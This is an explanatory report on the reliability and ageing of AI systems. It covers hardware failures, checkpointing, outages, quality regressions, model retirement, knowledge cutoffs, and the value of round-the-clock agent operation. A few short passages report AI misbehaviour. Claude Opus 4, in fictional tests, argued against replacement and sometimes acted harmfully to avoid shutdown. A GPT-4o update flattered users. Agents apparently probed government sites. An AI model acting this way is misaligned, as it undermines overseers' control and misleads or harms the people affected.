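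The rule is useful partly because it needs little information. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that it works as an approximation even when the hazard rate isn't constant. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, add the time a restart takes. If a restart takes ten minutes in the second example, the best interval under their formula rises from 5.5 to 6.8 minutes. The difference shrinks as failures become rarer.

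More than 90 percent of Llama 3's training time was useful, and interruptions required significant manual work only three times in 54 days. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a review in which failures took up 56 percent of the time Meta spent training OPT-175B, an earlier language model.

### Letting the healthy chips continue

Checkpoints become less effective as jobs grow, because failures come more often and restarts take longer. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up communication between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger scale took about ten minutes. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes ten, only eight minutes, or 44 percent of the time, are left for training. Some of that time also goes to repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

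Dividing the GPUs into 12 groups keeps one failure from stopping the whole job. Each group trains a complete replica of the model on different data, and the replicas combine what they have learned after every step. When a GPU fails, its replica drops out for repairs and the other 11 continue. The repaired replica then copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a zero to the next update, which puts it back in sync with the others.

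In this design, a failure still stops everything for about three minutes. For the next seven minutes, 11 of the 12 replicas work, and for the remaining eight, all 12 do. Useful time is (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80 percent.

The researchers tested the design on 98,000 GPUs only once, and briefly. The job stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Stops of that length would give about 72 percent. They then fixed two causes of delay, which should reduce the total to about three minutes, but had not yet repeated the full-scale test.

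How much the new design helps also depends on the disputed failure rate. With a failure every 50 minutes, stopping everything for ten minutes each time would still leave 80 percent useful time, and the new design would raise that to about 93 percent. There is a good case for the new design at either rate, but the 44 percent figure may understate the old method's useful time.

Training with a missing replica could produce a worse model, since some steps use less data. Tests with small models on 256 GPUs showed more fluctuation after failures but no clear difference by the end. Nobody has compared the two methods on a full-size model, which would mean paying for the same training run twice.

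On newer hardware, a single failure can stop more GPUs. Manufacturers now link as many as 72 GPUs so closely that they work almost as one, and if one fails, the whole group may have to stop. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, calculate that when GPUs work in groups of 64, the failure of 0.1 percent of them typically puts about 6 percent out of use, and sometimes nearly 10 percent. They propose letting a damaged group carry on with its remaining GPUs, which cut the loss to 3 percent or less in simulations.

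### What breaks

GPUs caused 268 of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3 training, or 64 percent, by the paper's own counts. The paper reports 58.7 percent because it gives the wrong percentage for the largest category. The table compares that job with the later one on 32,000 GPUs.

| Cause | Llama 3 training | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% |
| The GPU's main memory | 17% | 23% |
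| Devices on the server's internal connections | None listed | 18% |
| Software bugs | 13% | 7% |
| Network switches and cables | 8% | 5% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 8% | 6% |
| Silent data corruption (and other numerical errors in the later job) | 1% | 5% |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in faulty GPUs to fixing particular problems and quickly removing GPUs that malfunction. Many of the faults in internal connections came from a bug in the storage drives' software that left the drives unable to save anything. Failure rates can therefore change a lot within a year even if the chips stay the same. On the larger of Meta's research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

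A few machines often cause a large share of the problems. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a suspect server out of a job. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that tests servers and removes weak ones before they join a training job. More thorough testing raised the mean time to failure from 9.2 to 16.7 hours. The simple model with one hazard rate for every GPU is therefore good for predicting how often a job will stop, but misleading about which machine is likely to be responsible.

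Some faults slow a job down without stopping it. Because the GPUs wait for one another after each step, one slow GPU can delay thousands of others. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. The speed of Llama 3 training also varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

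### Wrong answers without an error message

A chip can also calculate something incorrectly without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, describes a processor that returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53. The correct answer is 156. The processor got many other calculations right, and Facebook found the fault only because files were going missing from a database.

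Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that such corruption happens every week or two when training its Gemini models. Both figures could be too low because they cover only the cases that someone noticed or could estimate.

In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 interruptions came from silent corruption or from calculations whose result was not a number. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also built a test that runs the same short training job repeatedly on one server, with every source of randomness removed, and checks whether the results differ.

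Checkpoints protect a job from this kind of fault only if someone notices it in time. If a fault corrupts a weight at noon and the job saves a checkpoint at one o'clock, restarting from that checkpoint restores the error. Engineers then have to go back to a checkpoint saved before noon and repeat more work.

### How many spares?

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois. They estimate that each GPU server's *availability*, the share of time it could be used, was 99.5 percent. This amounts to seven minutes of downtime a day, or 44 hours a year.

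The availability estimate is probably too low. It assumes that every recorded error put a server out of action for an average of 0.3 hours. But the paper also reports 5,700 lost server-hours, and the 206 servers in its main analysis could have run for about 4.2 million hours over the same period. On those figures, availability was nearly 99.9 percent, or about 12 hours of downtime per server a year.

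Cui and colleagues also conclude that large jobs need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than they use, to cover failures. The range comes from a simulation of a month-long job that needs 800 GPUs at once. The job needs 160 spares (20 percent) if recovering from a failure takes 40 minutes, but only 5 percent if it takes five minutes.

In the simulation, a GPU has a 1 percent chance of failing each hour. If that applies to each GPU separately, as the 20 percent figure seems to require, the failure rate is about 500 times the interruption rate in Llama 3 training. The result is better evidence that fast recovery saves money than that clusters need 20 percent spare capacity. In practice, the K2 developers kept four spare servers for 60 in use (7 percent), and Lablup's cluster had three for 60 (5 percent).

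Few Delta users would have noticed a GPU failure. About a quarter of the 1.4 million jobs on its GPU servers did not finish successfully, but GPU errors accounted for only 4,322 of these, or about 1 percent. Jobs failed at almost the same rate on servers without GPUs.

### From chips to a service

Someone who rents a model over the internet is even better protected from broken chips, because the provider runs many copies and can send requests to the others while it repairs a faulty one. At the Llama 3 rate, a copy that needs eight GPUs should be interrupted about every 264 days, and one that needs 64 about every month.

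Outages lasting hours happen even when a provider runs many copies of a system, because the copies share software, networks and settings, and a fault in one of these can affect them all. If copies failed independently, two would be enough for most purposes. With each available 99.5 percent of the time, both would be down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. A provider with hundreds of copies would practically never have an outage.

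OpenAI had an outage of this kind on 11 December 2024. According to its incident report, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers had installed a new program to monitor its servers. On the largest clusters, the program caused so many servers to send requests at once that they overwhelmed the software that manages them. The engineers quickly identified the cause but needed that software to remove the program. All of OpenAI's services were down or impaired for more than four hours, although the GPUs were working.

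Switching to another AI provider doesn't always get around an outage. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. They run different models and have different owners, but both depended on Cloudflare.

Providers publish their availability on status pages, usually as a percentage. A service that is available 99 percent of the time is down for 88 hours a year, compared with 44 hours at 99.5 percent, 9 hours at 99.9 percent and 53 minutes at 99.99 percent. All of this downtime affects an agent that works around the clock, whereas an office worker who uses the same service would sleep through some of it.

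A status page can also overstate how reliable a service was for a particular customer. Statuspage, widely used software for these pages, normally counts an hour of "partial outage" as 18 minutes of downtime, even if all of an agent's requests fail for the full hour. It doesn't count "degraded performance" as downtime at all.

How the downtime is spread out also matters. If the 44 hours come in outages of a few seconds each, the harness can repeat each failed request and the billing project will barely slow down, but a single 44-hour outage could make the project miss its deadline.

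### Reaching the limit

Usage limits can also stop an agent while the service is working normally. Providers have a limited number of chips, so they restrict how much each customer can use the service. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, partly because some people were running its programming agent continuously.

Anthropic expected most customers on its cheapest paid plan to get 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4. That is enough to run one instance for 24 to 48 percent of the week, and the lower figure matches a person's forty-hour working week. Customers on the most expensive plan could expect 240 to 480 hours with Sonnet 4, more than the 168 hours in a week, because they could run several instances at once. They could expect only 24 to 40 hours with Opus 4, the stronger model.

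Those limits applied to particular models and plans in 2025. Customers who pay per token don't have the same weekly allowance, though they may still face limits on requests per minute, and cost may be their main limit on running an agent all night. Subscribers can lose far more working time to usage limits than to hardware failures and outages combined.

### Available but worse

A service can respond to every request and still give poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The faults were in how Anthropic ran the model, and the weights had not changed.

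The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, the proportion rose to 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. The third involved a bug in the software that translates programs for Google's AI chips. The bug sometimes caused the system to leave out the most likely next token.

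Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its usual tests didn't show the decline clearly, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so users' complaints seemed inconsistent. The company says it never reduces quality because of high demand or the time of day.

The first fault could easily be mistaken for fatigue. Once a conversation had reached the wrong type of server, later messages were likely to go there too. A user might have seen poor answers throughout a long session, then better ones after opening a new session. The new session would have helped because it reached a different server, not because it cleared the context. Comparisons between a long-running agent and a fresh instance therefore need to be repeated many times, preferably on different days.

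Providers can also unintentionally make a model worse when they update it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the mistake in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A status page that tracks only availability would not show this kind of failure.

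### Switching a model off

Sometimes a provider or a government stops a service deliberately. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it on 28 April, after making changes the authority had asked for. Four weeks is 7.7 percent of a year, so ChatGPT's availability in Italy that year would have been only 92 percent even without any other failures. A service with 99.5 percent availability would take 15 years to accumulate that much technical downtime.

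Providers also retire old models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days because many users complained. Users can usually switch to a retired model's successor at once, so the break in service may last only minutes. But a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions and harness to one model may have to test everything again.

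Safety concerns can also interrupt the development of models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026 and would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. Customers can still use existing models during a pause in training, but thousands of working chips can stand idle or do other work, and spare hardware wouldn't help. Because the pause has no set end date, nobody can plan around it as they would around a repair.

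### When every instance stops at once

Even with its outages, a rented model can be unavailable for less of the time than a person. British workers lose 2 percent of their working hours to sickness, four times the downtime of a service with 99.5 percent availability. Unlike sickness among workers, however, an outage can stop every copy of the model at once.

Suppose a company has 50 billing clerks who are each off sick 2 percent of the time. On a typical day, one is away and the other 49 can deal with anything urgent. Ten or more are very unlikely to be away on the same day, unless something such as a flu epidemic or a snowstorm affects them all. If the company replaces the clerks with 50 instances of one model, it will lose fewer hours over the year. But when the service fails, all 50 instances will probably stop together, and nobody will be available to send out urgent invoices.

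Faults in quality can also affect many instances at once. Fifty instances with the same wrong setting may all make the same kind of mistake, and using one to check another's work may not reveal it, whereas fifty clerks make different mistakes and one may notice another's.

A company can reduce the risk that an outage stops its work by keeping a second provider ready. This works best when the first agent's instructions, notes and unfinished work are in files that another model can read. The company has to pay for testing two models instead of one, and find out in advance whether both providers depend on the same data centre or network.

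## Do AI systems age?

Ageing is a lasting decline, so a server that breaks down every month but works perfectly after each repair is unreliable rather than ageing. Several parts of an AI system could decline permanently, at very different rates.

### Weights do not wear out

A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, fits in a file of 140 gigabytes. Disks fail and stored bits occasionally flip, so engineers keep several copies and calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file. If even one bit changes, the checksum will almost certainly change too. Engineers can then replace the damaged copy with a good one, which restores the model to its earlier state in a way that isn't possible for an ageing person.

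An exact copy of a model, running the same software on the same kind of chip, computes the same function as on the day of its release. Its answers can still vary as much as they did then, because most services pick each token partly at random and chips may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

In 2023, many users thought GPT-4 was getting worse. James Zou of Stanford University co-wrote a study of the question. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he says it is very difficult to tell in general whether the model had improved or declined. OpenAI had not published test results for every update to the model. OpenAI's dated "snapshots" of the model stay fixed, so they allow a fairer test.

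### A fixed model in a changing world

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends. If a tax rate changes after the cutoff, the billing agent may keep using the old rate, which was correct when the model learned it. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) studies such errors by asking models who holds a public office and comparing their answers with a timeline of office-holders. The comparison can separate outdated answers from ones that were never correct.

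The problem is older than language models. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) calls it "AI aging" and defines a model's age as the time since its last training. The researchers trained four standard types of predictive model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated launches, a model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later period. The researchers divided its average squared error in that period by its error at launch, so a result of 2 means the error had doubled.

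Predictions got worse as the models aged in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset tested. Some models declined gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate.

Apart from chance, a model with fixed weights can get worse only when the data change. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data cannot fully explain the decline, since both models faced the same changes, but the linear model may have relied on relationships that happened to last. The experiment shows that the same change can ruin one model and leave another unharmed, which makes it hard to know when to retrain.

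Language models are already somewhat out of date when they are new. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), models were less accurate on newer medical guidelines. The decline was roughly linear from year to year, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. This may be because people had little time to write about guidelines published just before the cutoff, so few training documents mention them. *LLMLagBench* (2025) similarly finds that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the cutoffs it measures differ from those developers declare by months to years.

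The decline can be large. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot invented references in academic papers. For four of nine models, including GPT-5.1, the false-alarm rate was 35 to 62 percentage points higher for newer papers, mostly published after the models' training data ended. These models apparently treated papers they had never seen as fakes. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because rewording the instructions could change the false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points.

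Not every test shows a decline. *Test of Time* (2025) covers eight leading models over 26 months. It finds no drop in performance after the cutoff on questions that a language model wrote from research papers, but it does find one on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Filling in a blank may depend more on having seen the original text, while answering a question written by a model may depend more on general skill. So there is good evidence that a model's knowledge goes out of date, but much less evidence that its reasoning does.

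Newer models may not keep their advantage for long. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper about questions on changing laws, describes earlier experiments in which newer models were more capable overall, but their performance often fell faster on questions about later events. This may be only because they started from a higher level.

### Bringing a model up to date

A model with web search can find the new tax rate, if it looks it up instead of relying on what it learned in training. According to *LLMLagBench*, small models are less likely than larger ones to decline questions about events after their training cutoff, which makes them more likely to invent an answer.

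The alternative is more training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on web pages collected after the models' cutoffs and tested them on questions from daily news. Five of the six got better at questions about events after their original cutoff. The average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, with larger gains for more recent events. The extra training therefore made the models only slightly less out of date.

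Five of the models also improved on questions about events before the cutoff, although training on new material often damages old knowledge. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in the new data were being crawled for the first time. The rest were old pages crawled again, so the training probably repeated much of what the models had already learned.

These averages don't show how many individual answers changed. After the extra training, the largest Llama model went from wrong to right on 16 percent of the true-or-false questions about later events and from right to wrong on 14 percent. Some of these changes could be due to guessing, but a company that updates a model can't assume that every answer it relied on will still be right.

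In the same study, models that had trained on more text for their size tended to gain less from further training, which looks a little like ageing through use. If this holds generally, a heavily trained model would be worse at learning, even though its existing abilities had not declined. But the pattern comes from only six models of different designs, and one of them does not fit it.

### Chips wear out slowly

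Microprocessors do decay, so Bostrom's claim that they do not is true only in comparison with brains. Electric current pushes metal atoms along a chip's fine wires until a gap forms, a process called electromigration. Charge trapped in the insulating layers of transistors slows the transistors down. The joints between a chip and its board can crack as they heat up and cool.

Heat speeds up most of these processes. In Black's equation, the usual model of electromigration, a wire's expected life is proportional to

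*j*^(−*n*) × e^(*E*/(*kT*)),

where *j* is the density of the current, *n* is usually between 1 and 2, *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a typical value, warming the wire from 80 to 90°C cuts its expected life by almost half.

Few studies have followed large numbers of GPUs for most of their lives. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), by George Ostrouchov and colleagues, analysed the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, using records that cover about six years and more than 100,000 years of combined GPU running time. A GPU's lifetime depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat from its position. The operators also had to carry out three rounds of repairs to the GPU assemblies and circuit boards. The study shows that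 GPUs can run for years in a data centre, but its failure rates partly reflect faults specific to Titan, and today's chips are very different.

The records for newer GPUs, such as those from the Delta system, are shorter, and Delta's A100 GPUs were busy only about half the time. Cui and colleagues measured errors on Delta rather than GPU lifetimes, but they describe one clear case of wear. When a row of a GPU's memory fails, the GPU can switch to a spare row. Once the spares for that part of the memory run out, the GPU can no longer repair faults there, and engineers replace GPUs that repeatedly report this problem.

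Another GPU on Delta had a memory error that lasted 17 days because no monitoring had prompted anyone to reset it. Under this report's definitions, that GPU was fatigued, whereas a GPU that has run out of spares has aged.

### Replacing chips that still work

A company may replace a chip long before it fails, because a newer one does the same work for less. But the purchase price can make the newer chip more expensive per unit of work. Suppose an old chip costs $2,000 a year to run and produces one unit of work a year. A new one produces four units and costs $13,000 a year, with $3,000 in running costs and $10,000 for the purchase price, spread over several years. The old chip's work costs $2,000 a unit, compared with $3,250 for the new one.

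The answer can change if the data centre has no spare electricity. Suppose the new chip uses one and a half times as much power as the old one. Each kilowatt given to old chips then produces three-eighths of the work it would produce with new ones. If customers will pay enough for the extra work, the company should replace the old chips even though they still run well.

Accountants estimate how long a chip will stay useful because they spread its purchase price over that period as depreciation. A $30,000 chip depreciates by $5,000 a year over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. A longer estimate makes current profits look higher. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their equipment and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

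Starting in January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Supporters of longer estimates point out that companies can move older chips to less demanding work when newer ones arrive. The dispute is mainly about how long a chip will be worth running, so a three-year estimate would not mean that chips fail after three years.

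### Models retire young

Developers withdraw most models while the hardware that runs them is still useful. The table gives examples, with retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a later version of OpenAI's list, and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. Release dates for the Claude models are from endoflife.date, a volunteer-maintained reference site. For OpenAI's models, the table uses the date in the version's name as the release date, and the retirement dates are the scheduled ones.

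| Model | Released | Retirement date | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 13 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 1.3 | 18 April 2023 | 6 November 2024 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
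| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |

Anthropic has the most complete record, with 19 retired models. Their median service life is 568 days, or about 19 months. The median was 20 months for models released in 2023 and 13 months for those released in 2025. Three of the seven models from 2025 were still available in late November 2026, but how long they last won't change that year's median.

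A person with a 40-year career would outlast about 25 models in a row if each lasted 568 days. The gap in working hours is smaller, because an instance that ran continuously for that long would work about 13,600 hours, which would take the average American worker seven and a half years. A company can also run thousands of instances of the same model at once.

Companies retire these models for reasons other than declining performance. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company has to retire old models as it releases new ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in line with their number. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

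### Keeping the weights

A retired model can be run again if its weights are kept. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but it did not commit to acting on them. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these promises go further than anything he has seen from other AI companies.

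Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about retiring models, including the needs of users and researchers. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and when it had no other options, it sometimes acted harmfully to avoid being shut down. Another, more speculative reason is that models may have interests that retirement could harm.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company retired that model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its website and, on request, to developers. Anthropic makes no such promise for other models. Saved weights are also little use unless someone maintains software and chips that can run them.

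Some people doubt that a company should always keep its models' weights. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons. Keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the possible interests of digital minds, calls the promise to keep weights a good precedent but doubts that it does much directly. If a mind belongs to a running instance, as Beckmann and Butlin are inclined to think, storing the weights does not preserve the mind.

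### What does a successor inherit?

Replacing a model can be an advantage. The new model usually has more recent knowledge and greater ability, and it works at full skill from the first day. Every instance of the billing agent can switch to it overnight. But a new model isn't always better at a particular job, as Claude Opus 4.8's results in running a simulated vending business showed.

Little of what most current systems learn in use is in their weights, and the billing agent's files remain after its model is retired. This weakens the opposite worry that each change discards what the old system learned.

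Fine-tuning, in which a customer gives a model extra training on the customer's own examples, is an exception. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the models they came from. A customer who has kept the examples could train another model on them, but existing customers cannot start such training through OpenAI's self-service system after 6 January 2027. Even plain text can be lost if it exists only on a provider's system. OpenAI's feature for storing reusable instructions was due to close on 30 November 2026, and the company told customers to move the text into their own software.

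Notes in ordinary language are the easiest thing to pass on to a successor. It can read that a customer has an unusual tax status, or that someone has already tried and rejected a solution. It generally can't use its predecessor's stored keys and values, because those numbers work only with the weights that produced them. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, reminders written by Claude Opus 4.6 helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one model can benefit from another's notes. However, the newer model wrote those reminders for the older one, while a successor has to use notes written by an older model.

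Some notes also suit only the model that wrote them. An instruction to split every long file into small pieces may have helped a model with a short context window, but it could slow down a successor that can read the whole file. People who use a model also learn which tasks to trust it with and which mistakes to look for, and those lessons may not apply to its successor. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch.

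For current systems, the advantages of replacement probably outweigh the losses, provided that customers keep good records outside the model. The losses would be much greater for a system that kept learning in its weights. After ten years with one company, such a system might be worth keeping even when a more capable model was available, for the same reason that companies keep experienced staff.

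## How much does continuous operation add to effective capability?

A week has 168 hours, so an agent that never stops works 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a forty-hour week. Over a year, the ratio is 4.9 for the average American worker and 6.6 for the average German. Outages that reduce availability to 99.5 percent lower the American ratio by only about 0.02.

This ratio compares how soon one person and one agent would finish the same job if they worked at the same pace and equally well. It doesn't measure quality, since an agent that makes bad decisions will make 4.2 times as many of them in a week. It also doesn't measure an organisation's total output, because a company can already staff a post around the clock with about five people. Working around the clock doesn't make the work cheaper. If an agent uses $10 worth of tokens an hour, a 168-hour week costs $1,680, compared with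 $400 for a 40-hour week, and a 2,000-hour project costs $20,000 whether it takes a year or three months.

Extra hours allow repeated attempts, which can improve the result if someone can tell good work from bad. Between Friday evening and Monday morning, an agent could attempt an eight-hour task eight times. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. But real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed every time at some of METR's tasks, and a weekend of further attempts would probably not have helped with those.

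### A project that still needs people

Suppose a project takes 2,000 hours of work. A person working 40 hours a week would need 50 weeks, and an equally fast agent working non-stop would need just under 12. Now suppose people have to do a tenth of the work during office hours, and the agent has to wait while they do it. Their 200 hours take five weeks and the agent's 1,800 hours take almost 11, so the project takes about 16 weeks. The speedup over one person falls from 4.2 times to 3.2 times.

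In general, let *f* be the share of the original schedule that round-the-clock work can't shorten, and let *R* be the ratio of hours. The project then finishes sooner by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*R*).

With *f* = 0.1 and *R* = 4.2, this gives 3.2. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors. However large *R* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/*f*, which is 10 in this example.

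The formula assumes that people do their share in a few long stretches. Suppose the agent needs an hour of someone's time after every nine hours of work. Someone answers its questions from nine to ten in the morning, and the agent works until seven in the evening, when it needs a person again. Everyone has gone home, so it waits until the next morning, or until Monday if it is Friday. The project advances by ten hours each working day, or 50 hours a week, and takes 40 weeks. People still do only a tenth of the work, but the gain falls to 1.25.

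Agents still need frequent help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, looks at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over half of those that agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may have been optional, and some may have taken only seconds. But even a quick question can delay an agent all night if nobody is awake to answer it. The company can avoid much of this delay by having the agent save up its questions and work on something else, or by paying someone to answer them at night.

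Waiting for experiments also counts towards *f*. If people's work takes 10 percent of the original schedule and waiting for results another 20 percent, *f* is 0.3 and the gain is 2.1. The gain may be even lower, because people already run experiments while they sleep. Suppose a researcher works for eight hours, starts a 16-hour experiment before going home, and needs the result to plan the next one. The researcher completes five rounds a week. An agent doing the same work completes seven because it also works weekends, so the gain is only 1.4.

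An agent could do better by running several experiments at once, if they don't depend on one another and there are enough chips. It could also spend the 16 hours thinking about what to do next, though that would use chips that could be running experiments.

### Are the extra hours already in the forecast?

Some forecasts estimate how much work AI systems could do from the number of chips available. If such a forecast already assumes that the chips run all day, multiplying its result by 4.2 counts the nights and weekends twice. The total depends on how long the chips run, not on whether any particular agent rests. If every agent had to sleep for 16 hours a day, its operator could run two others in turn on the same chips while it slept, and the chips would do as much work as before.

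Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* is an example of a forecast that already accounts for continuous operation, because it compares a full day of GPT-5's output with a person's eight-hour workday. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, eight hours of thought is about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also estimates how many tokens GPT-5 needs to do an hour of a person's work on METR's tasks, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

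Both methods divide a 24-hour day of AI output by an eight-hour day of human work, so the 7 million "workers" include a factor of three for the longer day. The figure leaves out only weekends. Including them would raise it by a factor of 7/5, to almost 10 million, which makes little difference to such an uncertain estimate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses a different calculation in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that AI companies could soon run the equivalent of 100 million AI researchers, "day and night". He expects tens of millions of chips to generate about a trillion tokens an hour and assumes that a person thinks at 6,000 tokens an hour. This gives roughly 200 million researchers, or 100 million after he sets aside half the chips for experiments. Because both rates are hourly, the result is the number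 of researchers thinking at any one moment. It doesn't account for the AI researchers' longer hours, so multiplying by 4.2 would be correct in this case. The 100 million would work as many hours in a week as 420 million people with ordinary jobs.

He also seems to leave out the longer hours when he says that researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people could each do a year's work in a few days. That fits a hundredth of a calendar year, which is 3.65 days. But a person works only about 1,800 hours a year, and a researcher thinking 100 times as fast could do that work in 18 hours.

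The omission hardly affects his argument. Because chips for experiments would be scarce, he expects a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress perhaps ten times faster, an estimate he considers conservative. If the same relationship holds at every scale, with the speed of progress proportional to effort to the power of one sixth, 4.2 times as much effort would speed up progress by only 27 percent.

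Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, has published some models that include a separate term for working hours and others that don't. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a common approach without one, in which the amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Adding a term for hours would count them twice if the computing power already runs around the clock.

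By contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, counts copies running at the same time. They expect that within a few years, a company able to train a leading model will also be able to run many millions of copies of it, which they compare to millions of top researchers. If each copy does as much per hour as a researcher, this comparison leaves out the copies' longer working week. But they also warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to produce what an expert thinks in one second, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. This uncertainty about speed matters far more than the factor of 4.2 from the longer working week.

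*Exponential Shift* (McNamara and Marpu, 2025) compares the hours worked by people and digital labour, but its figure for people is too high. It puts their duty cycle at 33 percent "due to 8-hour days and time off", and that of digital labour at nearly 100 percent. Eight hours is a third of a day before any time off is counted. Weekends reduce the figure to 24 percent, and holidays and other leave reduce it to about 20, so the ratio of hours is closer to five than three.

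They also put the cost of a person at $14 to $55 an hour and that of digital labour at $0.10 to $0.50 for basic text processing. This comparison of hourly costs is already complete, because employers don't normally pay hourly workers for the time they spend asleep. Multiplying the saving by three because the machine also works at night would be another case of double counting.

Continuous work increases total output when it uses chips that would otherwise be idle. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that commercial services use only half their capacity on average, because they need the rest for busy periods. If most customers are asleep at night, agents could use some of the spare capacity then. This could at most double the output of such a service, which would still need to keep some capacity free.

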